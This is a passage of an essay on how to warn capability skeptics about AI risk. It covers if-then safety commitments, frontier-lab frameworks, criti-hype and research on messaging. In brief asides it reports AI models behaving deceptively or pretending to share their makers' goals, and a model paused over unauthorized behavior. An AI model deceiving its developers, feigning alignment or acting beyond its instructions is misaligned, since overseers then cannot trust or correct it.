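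The next dispute was over the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic decided Mythos 5.2 had not crossed when it released the model. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that AI had nearly doubled the speed of the company's research. That estimate concerned a newer internal model, though he thought the two were reasonably close in ability. He agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but complained that nobody knew what result would have counted as crossing it. A threshold like that has the same defect as a milestone with no resolution criteria.

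Anthropic apparently did declare the research threshold met in the same month. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays two reports. One is that the documents for Anthropic's stock-market launch first said the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and by November 10 said it "has met" it. The other, from the Financial Times, is that Anthropic announced on the eve of the launch that it had activated part of its policy. If both reports are right, the newer internal model could explain why Anthropic reached a different conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

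A skeptic who thinks claims about AI are marketing will notice when a company says the trigger for its commitment has been met. If the company judges this itself, it may have a motive to announce it early, because investors may see AI that speeds up its own development as a reason to buy shares. It may also have a motive to deny it. An outside estimate such as METR's is better evidence than the company's announcement or denial.

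Anthropic then did part of what it had stopped promising to do. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, chief executive Dario Amodei said on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. He said it would also start training its next model in January instead of November, and wait 14 days before using any newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei described the six-week delay as proactive and not caused by any particular security or safety risk. His statements don't show whether the threshold had any influence.

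He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but KTVU quotes him as adding that "we would stop" if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely. This is an if-then commitment, but outsiders can't check whether its condition has been met, because only Anthropic can know what it believes.

### OpenAI's Critical level

Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk, including cybersecurity. According to the Carnegie Endowment's paper, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. Under the framework as rewritten in 2025, a model with High capability needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before release, and a model with Critical capability needed them during development as well.

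On September 1, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model, but restricted the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. The later rule required OpenAI to judge its safeguards sufficient, whereas the original rule would have required it to show that they lowered Astra's rating by two levels, from Critical to Medium.

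This fits Karnofsky's proposal better than a broken promise would. The "then" part of his proposal allows a company to release a model with dangerous abilities if determined users can't reach them. Whether OpenAI met that standard depends on how well the restrictions hold up against skilled attackers. Karnofsky thought a dedicated and perhaps external team should test this.

The case shows that skeptics take a risk when they accept a commitment because they assume its trigger will never be met. Someone who accepted OpenAI's framework in late 2023 because he thought the Critical level was science fiction would have been wrong in less than three years, at least by OpenAI's own assessment. He could still doubt that AI will ever do most skilled work.

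According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. The concern was whether the model stayed within its instructions, which a trigger based only on capability would not have covered. Commitments may need a second kind of trigger, based on conduct.

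*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such triggers have already been met. It asks readers to imagine what triggers they would have written in 2020, and suggests they would have called for a pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' goals. AI models have since done or nearly done these things, so the post concludes that companies should pause now. The exercise helps people notice how far their standards have moved. But the writer chose the triggers after learning what had happened, and nobody who doubted the danger in 2020 agreed to them. Skeptics can fairly reply that they would have asked for actual harm, or for the behavior to appear outside a test.

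### A government's use of the conditional

Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to hold back companies that saw large commercial opportunities, and he thought governments would have to enforce the promises that proved practical. Some researchers have proposed planning this enforcement in advance. Transformer describes a paper that calls for a "blueprint" matching conditions that may arise, such as a new AI capability or a demonstrated harm, to possible government responses.

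California used the conditional form more cautiously. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to advise the state. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argues that if the people who warn of the most extreme risks are right, doing nothing now would be extremely harmful. The report doesn't claim that catastrophe is likely, and the experts say they are uncertain whether those warnings are right.

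This conditional alone would justify very little, for the same reason as in Victor's case. A great harm has to be multiplied by its probability, and the experts don't give a probability. The report also notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The comparison is weak because physicists could calculate the effects of a chain reaction, but we have no comparable theory for predicting what a more capable AI system would do.

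But the recommendations are modest enough to hold up despite these objections. The experts favor more disclosure by developers, outside assessments, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Most of these measures would help people find out whether the "if" is coming true, so the report avoids the foreshortening that Nordmann criticized. The recommendations also closely resemble the list that Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team endorsed five months later.

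California enacted a law along these lines, SB 53, in September 2025. GovAI credits the companies' frameworks with laying the groundwork for it and for New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the state can punish a company that breaks its commitments. But each company still writes its own framework, including the triggers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who says Anthropic responded by creating a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy. Calvin says this framework has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally, which is where AI that speeds up AI research would be used.

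## When the framing reads as evasive

A skeptic who hears "if AI reached this capability" may wonder why the speaker won't say whether she thinks it will. He may suspect that she is hiding a stronger belief, that she is advertising AI by calling it dangerous, or that she says "if" only when someone challenges her. These suspicions need different answers. For example, if she says AI will probably reach the capability, she addresses the first suspicion but may strengthen the second.

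### The charge of hiding a stronger belief

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, accuses people on his own side of being evasive. He thinks many people who fear superintelligence, especially those in policy jobs, talk about some milder danger because they expect it to sound more respectable.

Soares gives examples in the comments below the post. In one, someone who fears superintelligence says only that we can all agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. In another, someone who thinks disaster is a substantial risk says the subject deserves attention even if the chance is very small, or that AI companies endanger civilization in "unlikely but extreme cases". He objects to these statements only when the speaker believes something worse, so they can be honest when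 the speaker doesn't. He approves of telling someone "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" if the speaker believes it.

His test is whether the speaker has plainly named the key issue and said how dire she thinks it is. She doesn't have to be rude or as frightening as possible. She can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree with her and that they can still work together where their interests overlap.

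The sample conditional message passes half of this test. It includes the danger, that people will lose control of AI, but not how likely the speaker thinks it is. Dana gives such AI a 5 percent chance and Omar gives it 60 percent, but if Omar used the message, a listener could easily think he shared Dana's opinion.

### Soares's evidence that plain speech works

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out and that this could start in as little as three years.

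He also reports how people responded when asked to endorse the book, which does not soften its message. Of about seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The authors could reach some people, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, through distant personal connections. Nearly all of them took the subject seriously, and most endorsed the book. Famous strangers seldom replied. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some officials praised the book privately.

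Five out of seven is a high rate, but the authors chose whom to ask. They also lost track of their attempts, and Soares says he has probably forgotten some that failed. Nobody sent a gentler version of the book to a similar group, so we can't tell from the endorsements whether bluntness won people over or just didn't put them off. A reader who selected the post for wider attention on LessWrong found it only moderately convincing, reasoning that the authors had probably picked the strongest snippets of praise.

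The evidence is an even weaker guide to capability skeptics. The official at the dinner already expected superintelligence. Soares says some of the endorsers started out quite skeptical, but he doesn't say whether they had doubted that AI would become powerful or doubted that it would be dangerous.

One commenter described the results of the opposite strategy. During about a year at PauseAI, he had expected people who joined for other reasons to start worrying about extinction later. But when the organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, he saw no response. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. He now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. His experience counts against one indirect approach, though he had no comparison group either.

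Soares and a friend also disagreed about the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens human extinction. The friend, who helped write the bill, concluded from the veto that the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that it was too mild, because people who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports. He concedes that each of them read the veto as support for what they already thought.

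### Objections to Soares

One commenter asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said this might be hindsight. The commenter also thought the dinner showed which beliefs go over well, not how a speaker should express them, and that politicians had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved.

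Another objection concerns people who are unsure. Soares suspects that campaigners torn between a 25 percent and a 90 percent chance of disaster sound vague to officials, when they could say confidently that the race to superintelligence is reckless and should stop. A commenter answered that for someone who puts the chance at 25 percent, there are many possible futures in which a campaign to stop AI makes things worse. He compared it to Iranians confidently demanding an end to the Shah's regime when very different outcomes could follow. He is right that such a person can't honestly just say "stop", because a speaker who has doubts must include them to pass Soares's own test.

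A third commenter warned against presenting a disputed claim as obvious, because listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots and find it harder to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" Soares agreed that a speaker should take account of what the listener believes. With a capability skeptic, this means saying outright that the forecast is disputed.

Soares also claims that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the chance of danger is really small. This is wrong, at least about existential catastrophe. The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project knew the arguments well and still finished with a median estimate of 0.12 percent. A speaker who tells skeptics that every informed person is worried gives them good reason to distrust her.

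### The charge of advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a technology's hype and even adds to it. The critic accepts the company's account of how powerful its product is, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype*, an essay from a design school in Karlsruhe, applies the term to a widely reported letter warning about AI. The essay grants that AI is dangerous, but mostly because of surveillance and data theft, and accuses the Western media of repeating the letter's dramatic claims uncritically. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's idea, admits that its makers are often fond of this kind of doom themselves.

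NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes Vinsel's related complaint from 2024 that many academics denounce technology's harms but then study the latest hyped invention, which few people use and which hasn't yet harmed anyone. Nordmann made a similar complaint about nanotechnology. This complaint no longer fits chatbots, which millions of people use, but it does fit superintelligence.

Emily Bender, whose argument about language and meaning Bowman examined, and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further. KQED, introducing an interview with them, summarizes their view that AI's boosters and its "doomers" are flip sides of the same coin. Penguin's description of their book, *The AI Con*, answers "no" to whether AI will take over the world, and calls such fears symptoms of the hype that corporations use to justify data theft and devalue human creativity. That description is an advertisement, and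 Soares's post ends by asking readers to order his book in advance, but neither fact is evidence of who is right about AI.

Vinsel's charge is about the effect of a warning, so it can apply even to a sincere critic. Soares can't answer it by pointing out that he sells no AI and wants companies to stop building it. Bender and Hanna also claim that machines with such power aren't coming, and a speaker needs evidence for P(A) to answer that claim.

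Using a conditional only slightly weakens the charge that the speaker is advertising AI. A company can't quote her as saying that its product is powerful or soon will be, but she has asked people to imagine AI doing most skilled work unsupervised, which is what the company wants its investors to imagine. Advertisements use conditionals too. A bank that asks "What would you do if you could retire at 50?" is advertising its savings plans, even though it hasn't promised anything.

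The speaker's request may do more to answer the charge than the word "if" does. The sample message calls for independent tests that could delay a product or embarrass its maker, and advertisers rarely request that. Still, a suspicious listener can reply that large companies welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Soares quotes J. D. Vance objecting that regulation would entrench the companies already in the lead. The speaker could answer this objection by proposing that the tests apply only to the largest developers.

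She could also build the argument on the listener's suspicion, as in this invented version:

> AI companies tell investors that their systems will soon do most skilled work without supervision. Nobody should take their word for it. Governments should require independent tests before companies release the most powerful systems, to check what the systems can do and what harm they could cause. If the companies are right, the risk of people losing control of these systems will be high.

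Here the companies make the forecast. A listener who thinks they are lying has his own reason to want the tests, because tests could expose the lie. But if the speaker is privately sure the companies are right, she is only pretending to distrust them, and the first charge applies to her again.

Researchers could test whether warnings promote AI by showing a warning to some people and an unrelated text to others, then asking both groups how capable they think today's products are and whether they would invest in them. If the warning made no difference, Vinsel's charge against that message would be much weaker.

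### The charge of retreating and returning

A speaker can also use a conditional to avoid defending a stronger claim. She makes the strong claim, retreats to the conditional when someone challenges her, and returns to the strong claim once the challenge has passed. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this the motte-and-bailey, after a kind of castle whose occupants lived in an open courtyard (the bailey) and withdrew to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. Soares notices something similar in phrases such as "help mitigate extreme risks", which let a speaker pretend that the risks are "tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday".

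Suppose Omar opens a talk by saying that AI will do most skilled work within a few years. Victor, in the audience, asks how he knows. Omar replies that he is only making a conditional argument, and reads out the first sentence of the sample conditional message. Victor doesn't object to that. Omar then concludes that, with so little time left, governments must halt the training of larger models.

Victor agreed to the "if", but Omar has behaved as though Victor had agreed to "within a few years". Nordmann's foreshortening can happen by accident when a speaker gets absorbed in the consequences. But Omar weakened his claim because Victor questioned it, so Victor has more reason to think the foreshortening was deliberate. He may also remember the talk and distrust the next campaigner who says "if".

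Omar could have prevented this by putting his own probabilities beside the conditional:

> I think there is about a 60 percent chance that AI systems will be able to do most skilled work without supervision within twenty years. If they can, I put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 20 percent. Even if you think my first number is far too high, I ask you to support independent safety testing of the most powerful systems before companies release them.

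When Victor challenges the forecast, Omar now has to defend 60 percent or openly revise it. One commenter on Soares's post noticed that the plain statements Soares approved of used "I", while the softened ones used "we can all agree". Saying "I think there is a 60 percent chance" expresses a belief without pressuring anyone to share it.

The numbers also show which requests depend on the forecast. By Dana and Victor's figures, a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $2 trillion multiplied by P(A). Tests that do this for $1 billion are worthwhile for anyone who puts P(A) above 0.05 percent, which includes Dana. A halt to training that removed the same share of the risk but cost $500 billion would be worthwhile only for someone who put P(A) above 25 percent. Omar can defend such a halt on his own estimate, but he can't tell Dana that she should support it because she accepted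 the conditional.

A speaker may also retreat to the claim that even a tiny chance of catastrophe deserves attention. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that people constantly hear such arguments for all sorts of causes and learn to ignore them. He had also seen critics treat them as a dishonest trick. A speaker who puts the chance at 60 percent invites this reaction needlessly by saying "even if it's unlikely." Someone who puts it at 1 percent should say so and argue that this is high enough to deserve attention.

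Defending a weaker claim is not always evasive. Omar could say, "I still think it's likely, but my case for the tests doesn't depend on that", as long as he doesn't then ask for something that does depend on it. Skeptics should follow the same rule. If someone calls AI useless, is shown a program it wrote, and says he only meant that it lacks general intelligence, he can't then argue that AI needs no regulation because it is useless.

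### What stated uncertainty does to trust

A speaker may leave out her probability estimate because she fears that admitting uncertainty will make people trust her less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 participants that tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust.

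In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only an estimate, 1,484,000 people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence. Trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19 respectively. The range made no statistically significant difference to either kind of trust, but the sentence lowered both.

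The table shows the average effects when the researchers combined their four online experiments, measured in standard deviations.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

On the IQ-like scale used earlier for two-sided messages, the sentence lowered trust in the number by about 8 points. The range lowered it by about 2 points and had almost no effect on trust in the source.

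The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers of a real article. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 percent, some that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9%", and some saw the estimate with a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain than those who saw the plain number did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians behind it about as much.

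These experiments concerned present facts that someone had already measured, whereas P(A) in a warning about AI is a forecast that nobody can check for years. The comparison between words and numbers is also not quite fair, because "somewhat higher or lower" tells a reader less than a range does. People may have disliked the vagueness rather than the use of words. The sample conditional message is just as vague about the chance of A.

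Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 participants. Giving a numerical range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect.

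An average reaction near zero can hide opposite reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, 25 to 49 percent of participants in one set of studies took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. So a speaker who gives a range should expect a few listeners to think less of her for it.

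### Which kind of uncertainty the speaker admits

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants in total. It sorts the uncertainty in each message into four types. The table adds an invented example of each type from the AI debate.

| Type | What the speaker admits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient | A known gap in knowledge | "Nobody has studied how reliable these systems are over several months." |
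| Technical | A range or probability | "I think there is a 60 percent chance." |
| Consensus | Disagreement among experts | "Researchers disagree about whether this will happen." |
| Scientific | That any finding may change | "This is our best understanding today, but later research may change it." |

Gustafson and Rice found that most of the harmful effects, such as lower credibility, came from experiments on disagreement among experts, which never had a positive effect. Technical uncertainty, such as a range or probability, had only positive effects or none. This is encouraging for a speaker who wants to state her own probability. But Gustafson and Rice covered only public communication about science, such as news articles, so their findings may not apply to a campaigner talking to one skeptic in the street.

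A later and less encouraging analysis, *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025), combined 43 articles. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while disagreement among experts had a small negative effect of −0.12. The paper groups technical uncertainty with expert disagreement rather than with gaps in knowledge. Both reviews suggest that reporting expert disagreement puts a speaker at some disadvantage, but she should still report it because experts do disagree about AI risk.

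It is unclear whether skeptics react differently to admitted uncertainty than people who already agree. In the fourth experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, on migration figures, people's attitudes to immigration affected how much they trusted the number but not how they responded to the uncertainty. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), however, expected uncertainty to lower trust more when the evidence fitted what people already believed. The title of their paper, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, states that this fit matters. If the effect runs in the direction they expected, a campaigner who admits uncertainty would lose more trust among her supporters than among skeptics.

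None of these experiments tested a conditional argument. "Unemployment may be higher or lower" weakens a claim about unemployment, whereas "if A happens, H is likely" makes a definite claim about how likely H is given A. The experiments are more relevant to the sentence in which Omar gives his 60 percent.

### Dodged questions and receptive language

When a listener asks "Do you think this will really happen?", the reply "If it did, it would be very dangerous" answers a different question. Todd Rogers and Michael Norton studied such replies in *The Artful Dodger* (2011). In a mock political debate, a candidate gave the same answer about health care after a question about health care, illegal drugs or terrorism. Listeners often failed to notice that he had dodged the question about drugs, and they didn't think worse of him for it. They noticed more often when he had been asked about terrorism,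 because the answer was so far from the question.

Rogers and Norton's research on dodged questions is the closest match here to a conditional used evasively, since the speaker answers a related question instead of the one she was asked. But a capability skeptic is more likely to notice the switch than someone watching a debate, because he has his own question firmly in mind. Rogers and Norton found that people caught more dodges when the question stayed on the screen during the answer. Listeners who detected a dodge rated the speaker more negatively. The speaker can avoid the problem by answering first ("Yes, I think it's more likely than not") and then giving the conditional.

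Hedging can also make a speaker more welcome. For *Conversational Receptiveness* (2020), Michael Yeomans, Julia Minson and colleagues trained a computer program to recognize language that people rate as open to opposing views. People who write this way acknowledge what the other person said, point out agreement and soften claims with words like "perhaps". Wikipedia editors who wrote this way received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In another study, people learned a short recipe for such language, and their opponents found their messages more persuasive and saw them as more desirable partners for future discussion.

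Receptive messages resemble the concessive framing more than the conditional one. A speaker who says "I agree that today's systems make careless mistakes, though I think they may improve quickly" acknowledges the listener's view and also says what she expects. A bare conditional does neither. She can also state her conclusion and still be receptive. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review suggests that leaving it unstated would usually make her less persuasive.

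### When "if" is honest

People normally say "if" about things they don't know. A mechanic finds that a car's brakes have failed and tells the owner, "If your brakes failed, you could have an accident." His statement is true, but it misleads her badly because she will assume he has no reason to think they have failed.

Dana can use the sample message honestly. She is unsure whether AI will ever do most skilled work unsupervised, and a listener who hears "if" will correctly guess that. Ruth, a hypothetical campaigner, is 97 percent sure that AI will do so within ten years. She says "if" because she has heard that skeptics find it less alarming. Each sentence in her message may be true, but she is relying on her listeners to misjudge what she thinks. If one of them later read her private emails, he would feel deceived, and he might well tell other people.

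Dana and Ruth use the same words, so a listener can't tell from the message which of them is being evasive. He has to ask, "How likely do you think that is?" Dana can answer without embarrassment. If Ruth replies vaguely or repeats the conditional, he has some reason to suspect her of evasion, though people also avoid giving a number because they have never worked one out.

Ruth can still use conditionals when she is nearly certain. She might say, "I think this is almost bound to happen, and I know you don't. Let's leave that aside and ask what would follow if it did." She has disclosed her belief, and using "if" to set the forecast aside helps them both find out whether they also disagree about the danger.

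Groups have another honest reason to speak conditionally. Suppose Dana, Omar and Ruth sign a joint letter but hold different views of P(A). The conditional may be the strongest claim they all accept. Readers could still conclude from the letter that every signatory is undecided. The three could prevent this by printing their estimates (5, 60 and 97 percent) beside their names, with the period each estimate covers.

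The same standard applies to people who oppose regulation. A company's lobbyist may argue that "if progress stalls, these rules will have been a waste" while the company plans its spending on the assumption that progress will continue. Legislators should ask him how likely he thinks a stall is and compare his answer with what the company tells its investors.

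## Experiments on messages about AI risk

The experiments on stated uncertainty and dodged questions used unemployment figures and mock debates, and most research on two-sided messages also concerns subjects other than AI. Some researchers have tested warnings about AI itself, but none of the experiments described here isolates the effect of a concession or a conditional, or reports results separately for capability skeptics. To isolate the effect, an experimenter would have to add an admission about today's AI, or change "AI will" to "if AI does", and leave the rest of the message unchanged.

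### Do warnings change what people believe?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

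On a five-point scale, people who read about existential risks rated AI's capability to cause such catastrophes 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first experiment and 0.25 points higher in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the difference was 0.31 points and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The effect on the five-point scale is modest but fairly consistent. It is less clear which belief changed, because participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm. They could have given a higher rating because they now expected AI to become more powerful, or because they now thought powerful AI was more dangerous. Hoes and Gilardi later asked about likelihood and impact separately, but their likelihood question was whether the harm would occur within ten years, which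 still combines P(A) with P(H given A).

The experiments also tested the complaint, common among AI ethics critics, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, and the existential headlines did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. The second experiment found one drop, of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, in how serious present harms seemed, but the third did not replicate it. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this is evidence about individuals. Talk of extinction could still affect which problems regulators and funders work on.

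Longer texts can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risk, including a warning that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change, favored a change by about 147,000 to 1 for AI's effect on society and about 37 to 1 for safety testing. The result for fear of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

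The fall in confidence is awkward for campaigners who end their warnings by asking for safety tests. But the reading may not have caused it. The researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the later questions may have drawn less confident answers anyway.

In the main part of the experiment, 718 other participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", while others used phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on most opinions. Changing "will" to "if" is a bigger change because it alters what the speaker claims, but this result is a reason not to expect a large effect from changing a few words.

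In March 2026, Soares, who urges people to speak plainly about AI danger, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

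| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The event had no comparison group, only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree with him. He made a direct case and answered objections, so nobody can tell which changed people's minds.

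The newcomers' large change also doesn't show that skeptics would respond, because newcomers started with about the same estimates as everyone else. The survey could easily have missed a skeptic's change of mind, since its lowest answer option was "under 5%". If Dana had attended and tripled her estimate from 1 to 3 percent, she would have chosen the same answer twice.

### Adding counterarguments to a warning

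The closest thing to a test of a concession is a set of four informal polls by AI Impacts, which also surveys AI researchers. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes these polls of about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the chance of extinction or substantial disempowerment "if humanity develops very advanced AI technology", read one argument and then estimated the chance again. Because the question is conditional, it measures P(H given A), so Victor, who thinks such AI is almost impossible, could give the same answer as a campaigner.

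In the first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. For example, its *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the argument that people will build highly competent AI systems with goals incompatible with human welfare, and that these systems will end up controlling the future. One counterargument is that AI may not tend to have bad goals. After reading an argument with its counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 80 polls.

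AI Impacts removed the counterarguments from the second and fourth polls, and estimates rose overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, with an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points.

This pattern agrees with the earlier finding that raising an opposing point without answering it works worse than not mentioning it. But AI Impacts compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to read the counterarguments or not, and the first poll was tiny. The counterarguments also disputed the danger itself, so presenting them concedes much more than admitting that today's AI makes careless mistakes.

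The polls also showed that ratings can be a poor measure of persuasion. One of the 11 arguments was a control, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it did little to raise their estimates. A reader suggested that they had judged it as an argument about music, which would explain the rating. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

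The argument from expert opinion raised estimates least. One reader attributed this to the argument's figure of about 5 percent, which was below participants' average starting estimate of 24 percent and their median of 11. If he was right, the same argument could raise the estimate of a skeptic who starts at 0.1 percent more. Bengio's survey figure, also 5 percent, might then worry the skeptics in a mixed audience and reassure many of the others.

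Another reader asked whether participants expected AI progress to stall. He thought many unworried people would worry if they shared his belief that powerful AI was coming soon. AI Impacts couldn't have tested this because it asked participants to assume that very advanced AI exists.

### What AI researchers found convincing

AI researchers are useful to study because they are harder to impress with vague claims about technology. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them about the future of AI and presented standard arguments for worrying about it. According to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, 51 percent reported five to six months later that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

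It is impressive when people still credit a conversation with changing their beliefs half a year later, and most experiments on messages don't check for effects that late. But people are unreliable judges of what changed their minds, and a "lasting effect" need not mean more worry. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who talked about something else. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates tried to predict which conversations would have lasting effects from information such as demographics, but found the analysis messy and gave up on publishing its details.

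Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 machine-learning researchers how much they liked, agreed with and learned from introductory texts on AI safety. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022) reports that the favorite was "More is Different for AI" by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Bowman, then texts by John Schulman and Russell. Participants tended not to like texts by Cotra and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Gates concluded that the researchers preferred technical texts written for their own field to philosophical ones.

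This is a good reason to give a programmer an argument about how AI systems work. It doesn't show that people dislike conditional arguments for being hypothetical, because the texts differed in author, length and subject as well as style. Gates and Burns also didn't show that any of the texts changed the forecasts of the researchers who rated them.

Field (2025) came closer to a proper experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 AI experts and got 111 responses. He randomly assigned each person one of four texts: an excerpt from Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-term forecast *Situational Awareness*, or a Wired article on AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" before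 and after reading.

Concern rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. This result is weak evidence either way because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. A comparison of two groups of 22 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is far larger than the usual effect of rewording a message.

Before reading the texts, 42 percent of Field's participants agreed that AGI was too far off to worry about, and only 27 percent agreed that existing methods could produce it. Field didn't report the texts' effects on these doubters separately. Only about nine people per text thought AGI was too far off to worry about, so he could have learned little from doing so.

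In the comments, one participant objected to simple claims of huge improvements within a set number of years and compared them to Kurzweil's extrapolations. Another complained that the text projected a trend "naively from a graph", which no scientific person would accept. Both complaints seem to be about Aschenbrenner's forecast. They suggest that some experts judge a direct warning by its forecast and may never consider its argument about danger. A conditional text would have avoided that objection, though these readers might have raised another.

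Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety terms, and suggested that unfamiliarity explains some of their skepticism. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The skeptics who spent 80 hours on the subject for the Forecasting Research Institute were still skeptical after learning the arguments.

### The case against talking about extinction

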